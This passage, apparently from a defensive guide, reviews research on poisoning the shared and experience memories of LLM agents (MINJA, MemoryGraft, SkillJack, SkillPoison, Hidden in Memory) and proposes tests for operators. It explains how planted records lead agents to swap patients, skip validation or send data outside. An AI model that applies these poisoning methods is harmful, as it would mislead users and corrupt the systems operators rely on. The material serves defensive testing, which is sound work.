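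The next step is to add harmless, clearly marked examples to a copy of the store and replay the requests. The operator should vary what the imagined attacker knows:

- the exact wording of the request;
- other requests on the same subject;
- two or three words that the request will probably contain;
- a phrase that appears in both the request and the planted example.

For each run, the program should count separately how often a planted example appears in the prompt, how often one ranks first, and how often every retrieved example is planted. Published rates may refer to any of the three, and a single planted example can appear in 100% of prompts while filling all the example slots in 0%. The replay should go through the complete system, including any hybrid scoring, reranking and filters.

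For the shared phrase, the operator should try rare words before an optimised trigger. If rare words succeed, the attacker doesn't need access to the encoder. If they fail, the operator can run GASLITE or AgentPoison, whose code is public, against the system's own encoder to estimate the worst case. The operator can also check whether the planted examples cluster together. In *GuardRAG* (2026), planted documents were closer to each other than to ordinary ones in 896 of 900 cases. This closeness helps an attacker's documents rank highly, but it may also help a defender find them.

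A planted example can be retrieved without causing harm. Ben-Tov and Sharif placed ten optimised passages among the Harry Potter books in a popular chat application and asked 20 questions. The application retrieved a planted passage for 13 questions, but only 7 answers took on the attacker's negative tone.

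## Testing whether an ordinary user can get bad examples stored

AgentPoison wrote bad records directly into the agent's memory. MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, adds them through an ordinary user's requests. The agent writes the bad record, saves it, and later retrieves it while working for another user.

The attacker wants the agent to replace a victim term, such as one patient's number, with a target term, such as another patient's number. If the attack works, when a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent carries out the request for the second patient instead and might return the wrong prescriptions.

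### How the agent comes to write the record

An agent has no reason to answer a question about one patient from another patient's file. The attacker therefore adds text to the request that gives the agent a false reason to treat the two as linked. The agent repeats the link as its first reasoning step and then works through the request for the wrong patient. Over the course of the attack, the saved record changes like this:

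honest record: (q_v, R_v)

first attack record: (q_v + added text, b + R_t)

last attack record: (q_v, b + R_t)

Here q_v is a question about the victim term, and R_v is the reasoning that answers it correctly. R_t is the reasoning for the same question about the target term, and b is the step that links the two.

The first attack record would probably do little harm, because its question is so long and odd that an ordinary request would rarely match it. The attacker therefore sends the same question several times, cutting a piece of the added text each time. The agent keeps writing the link because it retrieves the records it has just saved and imitates them. By the last round, the added text is gone and the saved question is one that any clinician might ask.

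The attack depends only partly on the gradual shortening. When Dong and colleagues left it out for three medicine swaps in a health agent, the share of attack questions that produced the intended record fell from 93.3% to 75.6%, but the share of later requests that the agent misdirected fell only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

### Three agents and their rules for saving

Dong and colleagues ran their experiments on three agents. The health agent wrote code to query patient records in two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The shopping agent used Webshop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The question-answering agent, which they built themselves, used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

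| | Health agent | Shopping agent | Question-answering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker swaps | patients (MIMIC-III) or medicines (eICU) | products | the correct answer for a letter four places later |
| Records in memory at the start | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| What the agent saves | everything | purchases that the user accepts | everything |
| Records retrieved per request | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Attack questions per swap | 15 | 15 | 10 |
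| Other users' requests | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Only the shopping agent has a rule that could keep a bad record out, but an attacker can get around it by asking for one product and accepting another. An independent check that the purchase matched the request might have rejected these records, but the paper doesn't describe one.

The attacker also contributes a large part of the memory. The attacker sends five versions of each attack question for patient swaps and six for other swaps, so 15 questions become 75 or 90 requests. In the MIMIC-III experiment, the health agent would end up with 75 records from the attacker and 54 from everybody else.

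### How often it worked

Dong and colleagues report two success rates. The injection rate is the share of attack questions where the agent wrote the reasoning the attacker intended. The attack success rate is the share of later requests containing the victim term where the agent's response included the malicious reasoning steps. Each row of the table averages nine swaps.

| Data and model | Injection rate (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Lowest and highest swap (%) |
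|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 | 43 to 77 |
| eICU, GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 | 87 to 97 |
| Webshop, GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 | 57 to 97 |
| Webshop, GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 | 93 to 100 |
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 | 40 to 100 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 | 30 to 100 |

The paper gives averages across the six rows of 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for later requests. The figures for single swaps are rough because each comes from only 30 later requests, or 10 on MMLU. A rate of 50% on 30 requests has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

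The injection rate measures what the agent writes, which matches what it saves only if it saves everything. The attack success rate doesn't measure the final harm, because it counts reasoning steps regardless of whether the agent completed the task. Still, an agent is very unlikely to confuse two particular patients by accident, so ordinary errors probably inflate these rates much less than they did for AgentPoison's question-answering agent.

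Requests without the victim term were mostly unaffected. Benign accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on average for the health and shopping agents. It fell by 10 points on MMLU, where honest records filled only about 3.2 of the five places in the prompt. Retrieving eight records reduced the loss to 4.4 points. (The paper lists exactly the same losses for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on all nine MMLU swaps, so one set may be a copy of the other.)

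Using a more capable model did not prevent the attack. GPT-4o was easier to misdirect than GPT-4 on the shopping task, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, followed the planted records on MMLU at least 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues also tried Llama-2-7B, but its accuracy on MMLU was below the 25% expected from guessing, so attacking it would have shown little.

### What happens when honest records compete

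With the same agent and model, the attack success rate was 57% on MIMIC-III and 90% on eICU. To investigate the difference, Dong and colleagues varied the number of requests from other users, using three swaps for each dataset. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

| Other users' requests | MIMIC-III (%) | eICU (%) | Webshop, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9 | 95.6 | 98.9 |
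| 50 | 61.1 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| 75 | 44.4 | 82.2 | 96.7 |
| 100 | 31.1 | 88.9 | 97.8 |

On MIMIC-III, quadrupling the honest requests cut the attack's success by more than half. The injection rate also fell, from 100% to 82.2%, although the paper's text says it stayed above 90%. The results barely changed on the other two datasets.

Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and have much the same structure for every patient. The word-overlap similarity from the support-ticket example shows why that would help the defender. Suppose a clinician asks for the first weight of patient 417:

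| Saved question (content words) | Source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| first, weight, patient, 882 | honest | 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75 |
| total, cost, patient, 417 | attacker | 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.50 |

The legitimate record ranks higher because it contains the right question, even though it is about the wrong patient. Each additional legitimate request makes such a match more likely. An embedding encoder can capture the meaning of a medicine or product name but gets almost none from a patient number, which may be why the planted records still ranked higher on eICU and Webshop.

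An operator therefore can't tell from the size of the memory whether it is safe. A larger memory protected the health agent on MIMIC-III but did almost nothing to protect the shop. The experiment also covers only small memories. Even with 100 honest requests, the attacker had written about 42% of the health agent's MIMIC-III records.

An earlier attack may make a later one less likely to succeed. When the memory already contained records from a different swap, success fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU, with one swap tested on each. According to the paper, both conditions included 100 honest records. But the 50% and 86.7% figures are identical to those from the main experiment, which used 50 honest records. If they were taken from that experiment, the extra honest records may explain part of the drop.

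In all these experiments, the other users' requests were unrelated to the victim term, so nobody else had asked about the patient whose records the attacker wanted to redirect. That assumption is generous to the attacker, because in a hospital the patient's own doctors would probably have asked several questions already.

### The health agent with a fuller memory

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that MINJA was tested under idealised conditions. They tested a health agent that already had some legitimate records in memory, including two about the victim.

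The experiment was small, with one pair of patients, one final question and 50 wordings of the attacker's added text. The memory held six legitimate records, four general and two about the victim. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Honest records at the start | Attack requests | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | up to 3 | 62 | 53 |
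| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 27 |

Six honest records were enough to stop nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved three records. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, but they didn't test a larger memory.

Their attacker was much weaker than MINJA's, however. It sent two to four requests, while MINJA's sent 75 in the MIMIC-III experiment. Their attacker also seems to have stopped shortening its requests too early. In the paper's printed example, even the shortened request contains the false link, so the agent never saved an attack question that looked normal.

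The retriever made the added text a serious handicap. It ranked records by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. The test question is about 70 characters long, and the added text in the shorter example is about 100. A saved copy of the question with that text attached is about 100 edits away from the clean question. The distance between two texts can't exceed the length of the longer one, so any genuine question of fewer than 100 characters would rank higher, whatever its subject. MINJA's finished records have no added text, so they would not have this problem.

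In the last row of the table, the agent retrieves ten records. If the researchers reset the memory between attacks, it held only ten, six honest and four from the attack, so all of them went into the prompt. The 38% would then measure only how often GPT-4o-mini follows four bad records among ten. (For Llama, the paper describes a memory that kept growing from one attack to the next.) The success rates with fewer records retrieved are better evidence of how well attack records compete for places in the prompt.

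Some of the reporting is also inconsistent. Several percentages are impossible with 50 runs, and the abstract names MIMIC-III although the patient numbers are in eICU's format. The paper's "injection success rate" appears to measure retrieval for one model and storage for the other, so it isn't comparable with the 98.2% from Dong and colleagues.

The large drop with GPT-4o-mini still supports the limited conclusion that a few legitimate records about the same patient can defeat a careless attacker. Neither study tested a persistent attacker who sends dozens of fully shortened requests to a memory containing a real history of the victim. That would be the most useful next experiment.

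### Attacks with fewer requests, and harm without an attacker

Sending 75 requests about one patient might attract attention. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction. The attacker's message contains text that makes the agent likely to retrieve the saved entry, and a command optimised to work in many contexts. When the agent retrieves the entry, it obeys the command rather than imitating a saved example as in MINJA.

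*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents a different attack, EvoBreak, which is spread over several tasks. Each task leaves behind an experience that looks harmless by itself, so a reviewer who reads one record at a time could approve them all.

Shared memory can also cause errors when every user is honest. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same health agent, now running on GPT-4o. In one example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves the exchange. When another user asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the saved definition and counts the wrong patients.

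Yang and colleagues wrote 25 such conventions for the two hospital databases and paired each with up to three related questions that the agent normally answered correctly. The saved convention changed the answer in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU. The researchers chose conventions and questions that could conflict, so these rates don't estimate how often such errors happen in practice. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that the user had no obvious way to notice. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user would see.

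Like the planted support ticket, these records contain no false claims. An attacker could state a convention that is reasonable in one context and wait for it to cause errors in another.

### Which products share memory between users

Developers have a good reason to share records between users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a system that pools users' experience but keeps each person's preferences separate. The system outperformed single-user memories on web navigation, personal assistance and coding with all four models. Sharing helped most when the user's own memory contained little relevant experience.

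Dong and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a product with shared memory, citing its "Improve the model for everyone" setting. They appear to have misread the setting. According to OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT*, it allows the company to use chats and saved memories to improve its models. Using one user's memories as training data doesn't put them into another user's prompt.

OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams can use in ChatGPT or in the messaging service Slack, fit better. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, they keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT, but in Slack they keep one for each channel where a team has deployed the agent, so members of a channel share a memory. Wang and colleagues, who developed the MemPoison attack, warn that if a workplace assistant extracts facts from a group conversation, any member, or anyone who takes over a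 member's account, can influence its answers to the others.

According to GitHub, its coding assistant, Copilot, shares stored facts about a code repository with everyone who has Copilot Memory there, but only actions by users with write access can create those facts. Such users can usually change the code too, so they already have more power than MINJA's attacker. The feature has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

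Copilot's memory also differs from that of the agents in these experiments. It saves short facts with references to the lines of code that support them, and the agent is supposed to check those lines before using a fact. In the design that GitHub (2026) described in January, the agent loaded the most recent facts for the repository, so a planted entry would have to be recent but wouldn't have to resemble the request.

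GitHub tested the checks by planting false facts that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents caught the contradictions in every case, but doesn't say how many cases it tested. These were also the easiest false facts to catch. A misleading convention that the cited code seems to support would be a harder test.

In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running agents based on its Claude models, the developer decides whether a memory store serves one user, a team or a whole project. An agent can write to the store unless the developer makes it read-only. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that text from an untrusted source could lead an agent to save malicious content, which later sessions would trust. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organisation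 alongside writable stores for individual users. This would prevent one user's MINJA attack from reaching other users, as long as nobody copies users' records into the shared store without checking them.

Some current products do share memory between users, though many of these save notes or facts rather than worked examples as MINJA's agents do. Dong and colleagues tested none of these products, so their success rates can't be assumed to hold there. Even if each user has a separate memory, the text hidden in web pages and emails that Wang and colleagues describe can still end up in the victim's memory.

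### Trying it with two accounts

An operator can start with a harmless version of the test that needs no attack text, modelled on the study by Yang and colleagues. One test account states an unusual convention while carrying out an ordinary task. A second account then asks a related question, once with the first account's record in memory and once without it. If the answer changes, one user can affect another. It is advisable to repeat the test several times, because a model's answers vary even when the memory is unchanged.

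The next stage is to try a substitution between two invented customers or products in a copy of the system. At this stage it pays to count what happens at each step. Suppose the first account sends 15 attack questions and the second later sends 30 requests:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent writes the intended record | 14 of 15 questions |
| The record is still in memory the next day | 6 of 15 questions |
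| A later request retrieves at least one bad record | 12 of 30 requests |
| The agent carries out the substitution | 9 of 30 requests |

In this invented example, the injection rate is 93% by Dong and colleagues' definition, but only 40% of the attack questions left a lasting record. The final success rate is 30%. If the operator tightens the rule for saving, the second row should change first.

The result depends on the honest records already in memory as well as on the attack, so the copy should contain the real system's records plus a realistic number of invented ones about the victim. An empty memory exaggerates the risk, and one full of irrelevant records may do so too. The operator should run the test with 2, 15 and 75 attack requests. If only the largest number works, it may be worth testing a limit on how many records one account can add about the same subject. An attacker with several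 accounts could get around such a limit, so one run should spread the requests over more than one account.

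## Testing agents that learn from their own past tasks

MINJA works because the agent saves what it has just done and copies it later. An agent with an experience memory does this all the time, whether or not anyone is attacking it. It receives a request q, retrieves records of similar past tasks, and writes a sequence of steps R that imitates them. If a checker judges the task successful, the agent adds the new pair to its memory M:

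M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

The next similar request can retrieve that pair. A bad step copied from one record now appears in two records, and the second looks like independent confirmation of the first.

The checker usually evaluates only the result. If a data-analysis agent skips a validation step but still produces the right report, the task counts as a success and is saved to memory without that step.

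Whether the bad step spreads depends on how many copies each bad record produces:

new bad records per bad record = t × f × s

Here t is the number of later tasks that retrieve the record, f the share of those in which the agent imitates the bad step, and s the share of the imitations that pass the checker. With invented values of 5, 60% and 50%, each bad record leads to 1.5 more, and the number of bad records grows. If the checker passes only 20% of the imitations, each bad record leads to only 0.6 more, and the bad step tends to die out. Growth would slow once the copies competed for the same k places in the prompt. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* calls this problem error propagation and treats it as a risk of ordinary operation, so an agent's own mistakes can start it too.

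### Planting false successes: MemoryGraft

The attack in *MemoryGraft*, published in December 2025, puts false successes into this loop. The target was DataInterpreter, an agent in the MetaGPT framework. It writes and runs code to analyse data, and used GPT-4o in this test. The attacker gives the agent a file that looks like ordinary documentation but contains runnable code. When the agent runs it, the code creates a memory of 110 records and saves it where later sessions will load it.

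Of these records, 100 describe sound practice and 10 recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or sending data to an outside server. Each unsafe record is worded like a question an analyst might ask and is labeled as validated and safe. The attack uses no trigger, so any sufficiently similar request can retrieve these records.

The researchers then wrote 12 requests, for which the agent retrieved 48 records. Of these, 23 (48%) were poisoned. Poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory, so a random draw of 48 would have contained four or five.

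The agent searched its memory twice for each request, once with BM25 and once with embeddings. It used every record that ranked in the top three of either search, so a poisoned record had to rank that high in only one. Planted texts that matched a request only in meaning could therefore be retrieved, whereas Thornton's hybrid retriever kept them out.

The union can never return fewer poisoned records than either search alone, though they may make up a smaller share of the results. The study didn't test the two searches separately, so it is unclear how much the union helped. The effect may have been modest, because the union added only about one record per request. Each search returned three records for each of the 12 requests, or 72 in total, but only 48 of these were different, so the two lists shared two of their three records on average.

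The 48% figure has other limits. In at least half of the 12 requests, the user asks for the unsafe shortcut, such as skipping schema validation or bypassing failing quality checks. Such requests can be expected to retrieve records about skipping checks, and an agent that then skipped a check would be obeying its user. The attacker also supplied all 110 records, so the poisoned ones were not mixed in with a large history of real work.

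More importantly, the study measured only retrieval. Its abstract says the agent adopts the unsafe patterns, but the reported experiment doesn't test this. The attack also assumes an agent that runs code it finds in documents. Someone who can get code to run on the agent's machine may have more direct ways to do harm, although a poisoned memory lasts into other users' sessions. The paper proposes that agents sign their genuine records, but doesn't test this defence.

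### A malicious member of a team

Experiments on teams of agents with a shared memory give stronger evidence that a stored success can change behaviour. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026), three agents answered multiple-choice questions by debating for two rounds and then voting. One agent was malicious and aimed to make the team give a particular wrong answer to a particular future question.

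The malicious agent correctly answers an earlier question that is similar to the target question. It adds a note to its answer containing a false "correction", a description of the target question and an instruction to apply the correction only to that question. The note doesn't affect the earlier question, so the team succeeds and saves the whole discussion, including the note.

In the basic version of the experiment, the memory accepted a discussion only if the team's answer matched the official one. No real checker is that reliable, yet at least one poisoned discussion got through in 98.5% to 100% of cases. The check covered only the answer, not the rest of what the agents had said.

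The table shows how often the team switched from the correct answer to the attacker's. MMLU-Pro contains reasoning questions, TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions.

| Model | Attack | MMLU-Pro (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | claim made in the debate, no poisoned record | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
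| GPT-5.4 nano | poisoned record, attacker absent | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | poisoned record, attacker present | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | claim made in the debate, no poisoned record | 2.4 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | poisoned record, attacker absent | 48.8 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | poisoned record, attacker present | 87.8 | 92.6 | 89.9 |

The first row for each model is the control. The same false claim had little effect when a teammate made it, but a large effect when it came from the record of a past success. Gemma was better than GPT-5.4 nano at rejecting a teammate's claim but worse at rejecting the same claim from memory. One agent worked out the correct price in an arithmetic problem, then chose the wrong one because the stored correction matched the question.

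Ahn and Chang also measured each condition in the first section's formula for harm. For GPT-5.4 nano on MMLU-Pro, the rates were 98.8% for storage, 86.6% for retrieval and 38.0% for influence, which multiply to 32.5%. Influence was above 80% on the other two sets. Agents can often work out the answer to a reasoning question themselves, which gives them grounds to reject the note.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern in security agents that retrieve public write-ups about software flaws. The agents could reject a false claim that the code in front of them contradicted, but tended to accept one about an outside component they couldn't inspect. The effect isn't specific to experience memory, since these agents were following other people's published guidance rather than their own past tasks.

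The test made retrieval easy because the memory started empty and held at most ten discussions when the target question arrived, and the attacker could plant notes in three of them. Even if the system had picked three of ten discussions at random instead of the three closest matches, it would have retrieved at least one with planted notes 71% of the time. The attacker also knew the future question and the order of all the tasks. With G-Memory, a system that organises past discussions before reusing them, the retrieval rate fell to 51–58% for GPT-5.4 nano, and the overall success rate to 22–40%.

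A separate model that audited the transcripts afterwards missed many of the attacks. On the medical questions with basic memory, it flagged one of the earlier discussions in only 3% of cases. It read only transcripts from attacked runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The false note is a claim stored inside a worked example. The agents acted on that claim instead of copying the example's method. An operator who checks only whether the stored solutions are correct would miss the false claim.

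### Experiences condensed into rules

Many newer agents reflect on several past tasks and write a general rule or a "skill" (a reusable set of instructions for a type of task), rather than reusing their records word for word. The original record then no longer needs to be retrieved, because the rule or skill contains its lesson.

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) exploits the step where an agent turns examples into rules. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual problems with solutions that are correct for those problems but don't work on normal ones. Each comes with a warning that not using the solution would lead to disaster. When the agent reflects on these cases, it tends to write a rule that applies the unusual method everywhere.

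Unlike *MemoryGraft*, this study measured what the agents did afterwards. GPT-5.4, running in the agent system OpenClaw, scored 98.9% on mathematics with normal memory and 28.6% after the attack. It scored 96.0% without any memory, so the poisoned memory was far worse than none. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 93.1% to 69.4%. Its accuracy on tool-calling tasks fell only from 100% to 96.5%, but the agent took 3.1 steps per task instead of 1.3, which would raise the operator's costs.

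The paper suggests that more capable agents may be more vulnerable. Its mathematics results fit that idea, since GPT-4o agents kept 39% to 40% accuracy, but its medical results suggest the opposite, because GPT-4o fell to between 43% and 45%. The two models also ran in different agent systems, so we wouldn't draw a conclusion about capability.

### SkillJack and the disappearing evidence

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied in *SkillJack* whether a harmful record becomes harder to spot when an agent turns it into a skill. They wrote 65 task records that describe a harmful action in innocent terms, such as calling a transfer of data to an outsider a "backup". A system called SkillX turned these records into 264 skills. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the original records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills.

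The drop from 98.5% to 11.4% probably overstates how well the attack avoids detection. Rewording probably explains part of the drop. The judge flagged 36.7% of a sample when it saw only a skill's content, and only 10.0% when it also saw the harmless-sounding name and description. However, each record produced about four skills, and the harmful action may not have ended up in all of them. If it ended up in only one of the four, a perfect judge would flag about 25% of the skills.

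The reported attack success rates are 56.2% for SkillX and 89.2% for a second system, Anything2Skill. Ying and colleagues counted a success when the system selected a skill for a task and either the judge or a pattern search flagged that skill as a violation, whether or not an agent then did anything harmful. The rates also come from tests in which 305 of the 356 skills available to SkillX were poisoned and the Anything2Skill library contained only skills made from poisoned records. In a small supplementary check, the model wrote code with a dangerous call in three of four poisoned tasks and in neither of two clean ones.

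The more useful finding is that the attack often still worked after the poisoned records were deleted. The researchers ran the same 25 tasks under three conditions. The attack triggered on 17 tasks when the poisoned record itself was in the prompt, on 10 when the agent used skills made from the records, and on 8 when it used those skills after the records had been deleted. The paper's statement that 80% of attacks persist is the ratio of 8 to 10. The skill library was separate from the records, so the small drop may well be chance. An operator who deletes a bad record still has to find the skills made from it.

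### SkillPoison and genuine successes

Other researchers had trouble reproducing these attacks. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried SkillJack on two other systems that make skills. SkillJack planted the complete target behaviour in 3 of 9 attempts on Trace2Skill and none of 9 on AutoSkill. PoisonedEvolution, the attack from *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026), failed in all 18 attempts. Most failures occurred because the system rejected the record as unsafe.

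SkillPoison avoids this by using tasks that the agent completed correctly. Suppose a data agent replaces missing values with zero in sales tables where a blank means that nothing was sold. This is correct, and so are the records of it. But if many of these records give the zeros as the reason for success, the agent may write a skill for replacing missing values with zero, whatever a blank means. It would then corrupt a table of temperatures by recording missing readings as zero.

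The attack used 15 genuine successes per test, and every run used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In HANS, the agent judges whether one sentence follows from another. In PAWS, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in DS1000, it writes data-analysis code. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| | AutoSkill (%) | Trace2Skill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 94 → 24 | 92 → 13 |
| PAWS | 80 → 58 | 79 → 4 |
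| DS1000 | 54 → 44 | 54 → 36 |

The abstract's success rate of 95.71% comes from one cell, PAWS with Trace2Skill, and is the highest of the six. The lowest is 17.86%. Trace2Skill loads its skills into every prompt, while AutoSkill has to retrieve them, which may explain some of the difference on PAWS. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret than the success rates, some of which don't fit the paper's definition. For example, the PAWS results fit a test of 210 items, 165 of them answered correctly before the attack, but no whole number out of 165 gives 95.71%.

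An accuracy of 4% on a yes-or-no task means the agent almost always gave the opposite of the right answer. Any operator who measured accuracy after the agent updated its skills would notice this. The losses on the coding task would be easier to overlook.

The attacker has a lot of control in this experiment. It chooses all 15 records from which the agent forms the skill, so no honest user's experience competes with them. It also attaches notes explaining why the target behaviour led to success. The attack needed these notes on HANS and PAWS, where the genuine successes alone did no harm. Without the notes, accuracy with AutoSkill was 96% on HANS, slightly above the level before any attack, and 90% on PAWS. On DS1000, removing the notes made almost no difference.

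Zhang and colleagues also adapted *MemoryGraft* to this setting, which gives some of the evidence on behaviour that the original lacked. Accuracy on HANS with AutoSkill fell from 94% to 13%. In the other five combinations, the change ranged from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 4. Even for the drop on HANS with AutoSkill, the paper attributes only 28% to the intended behaviour, so false successes can do serious damage without giving the attacker much control over it.

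Two further papers assume an attacker who can only submit tasks. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) uses requests that lead the agent to produce misleading records. The agent then uses these records to rewrite a harmless skill into one with a backdoor. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies the same kind of attacker. Such an attacker is a more plausible threat to a public service than one who can annotate the agent's records.

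### Which stage of memory formation is attacked

These attacks interfere at different points in the process by which an agent turns an experience into a memory. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that changes one point at a time. The agent forms one memory under clean conditions and another under altered ones, then faces the same decision with each.

An attack succeeds if the agent switches to the attacker's choice. The attack success rate covers only decisions that the agent got right both without any memory and with the clean memory, which excludes most of its ordinary errors. The table shows the multiple-choice results for six models released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in every row, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest.

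| Point of attack | What changes | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | the attacker writes the memory directly | 20.4 | 90.6 |
| Evidence | fabricated records replace some genuine ones | 19.1 | 78.5 |
| Scope | genuine records no longer show where a rule stops applying | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Selection | the agent keeps a different subset of genuine records | 52.4 | 84.3 |
| Path | the agent processes the same genuine records in another order | 37.1 | 95.1 |

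The last three rows involve no false records. Claude Sonnet 5 went wrong about 20% of the time when the attacker wrote a bad memory directly, but about half the time when it had drawn the wrong lesson itself from a slanted selection of true records. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the same pattern, with failure rates of 31.7% and 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash were easier to mislead with directly written content. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that rejects suspicious memories will also form sound ones.

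Extra tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 help to explain the results. DeepSeek's rate of correct decisions rose from 29% with the slanted selection of records to 96% with the full pool, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the full pool also contained more evidence. Under the scope attack, DeepSeek was right 99% of the time where the rule applied and 27% of the time elsewhere, so a test limited to cases where the rule applied would have missed the problem.

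The order of the records affected decisions even when it was random. DeepSeek made the correct decision 78% of the time with the records in random order and 42% of the time with them in the attacker's order. For Claude, the figures were 84% and 62%. A good part of the effect in the table's last row is therefore due to instability, which would also affect an honest operator.

Pan and colleagues made these changes themselves and didn't test whether an outsider could. A user might influence the order by timing requests, but choosing which records an agent keeps would usually take deeper access. The rates show what happens if an attacker reaches a given stage, but they are little guide to how hard reaching that stage is.

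### Evidence from products

Among attacks on current commercial assistants, the one in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026) has the best evidence. A user asks the assistant to read a document or web page that an attacker has altered. Hidden text in it leads the assistant to save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The memory then affects later conversations in which the document or page no longer appears.

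The researchers used one language model to write attack texts and another to criticise the ones that failed, until they had a template that worked across many documents. They tested the template on 500 false memories about preferences and beliefs, and on 200 meant to change an agent's actions. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the first group and 91.5% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

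When the planted memory was in the prompt for a later, related task, agents acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. The researchers also tested all the stages together, from saving the memory to acting on it, with a separate program managing the memory. The attack then succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, but on at most 5% of unrelated requests.

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on public web interfaces. It succeeded in 22 of 25 trials on Kimi K2.6 and in 24 of 25 each on ChatGPT (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These trials confirm that the weakness exists in real products, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked in their own test system. This is how the attack could succeed in 24 of 25 trials on Claude even though Claude had earlier saved only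 6.5% of one group of attacks. The researchers also checked only whether the assistant saved the memory, not whether the memory changed anything later.

Cisco reported a flaw in the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic has since fixed it. The memory consists of notes and instructions that the agent reads when it starts work.

*Hidden in Memory* plants facts and preferences, and Claude Code's memory holds instructions, so neither case involves imitated examples. An agent can act on "the user wants X" without having seen a worked case of X. Attacks that plant examples also need to get something stored and retrieved, so the product evidence makes it more likely that outsiders could reach an experience memory too. It doesn't show that current models would imitate a bad example stored there. The best evidence for that still comes from laboratory systems such as those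 of Dong and colleagues.

Reports of real attackers are also indirect. *Hidden in Memory* cites a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security researchers on recommendation planting, in which someone gets an assistant to remember a recommendation that influences its later advice. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Yi Liu and others on malicious skills found in the wild, but they use it as an example of attacks on finished skills, which don't require the agent to learn anything. None of the studies described here documents a real attacker planting false successes in an agent's experience memory. Such attacks may be rare, or few operators may be looking for them.

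### Following one bad record over many tasks

A test of a learning agent has to run for longer than the tests in earlier sections, because the damage may come from the copies. The operator can choose a harmless but recognisable habit, such as saving an unnecessary extra file, and plant one successful record that contains it in a copy of the system. The agent then works through a few hundred ordinary tasks, saving its own records as usual. A second copy without the planted record does the same tasks as a control. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

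| Tasks completed | Records with the habit | Records with the habit, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 |
| 150 | 24 | 1 |

Here the habit is spreading, and deleting the planted record after 150 tasks would leave 23 others with the same habit. Deleting that record and running another 50 tasks would show whether the habit continues. If the agent writes rules or skills, the operator should search those for the habit too.

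None of the tasks should ask for the habit, or the test will have the same weakness as *MemoryGraft*'s requests. In some tasks the habit should be wrong, since the scope attack in *MemForm* was visible only in such cases. The operator should also run the same tasks in several random orders. If the control copies behave very differently between orders, the agent's memory is unreliable even without an attacker, and a single run with a planted record will be weak evidence about the attack.

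## Deciding what may enter the example store

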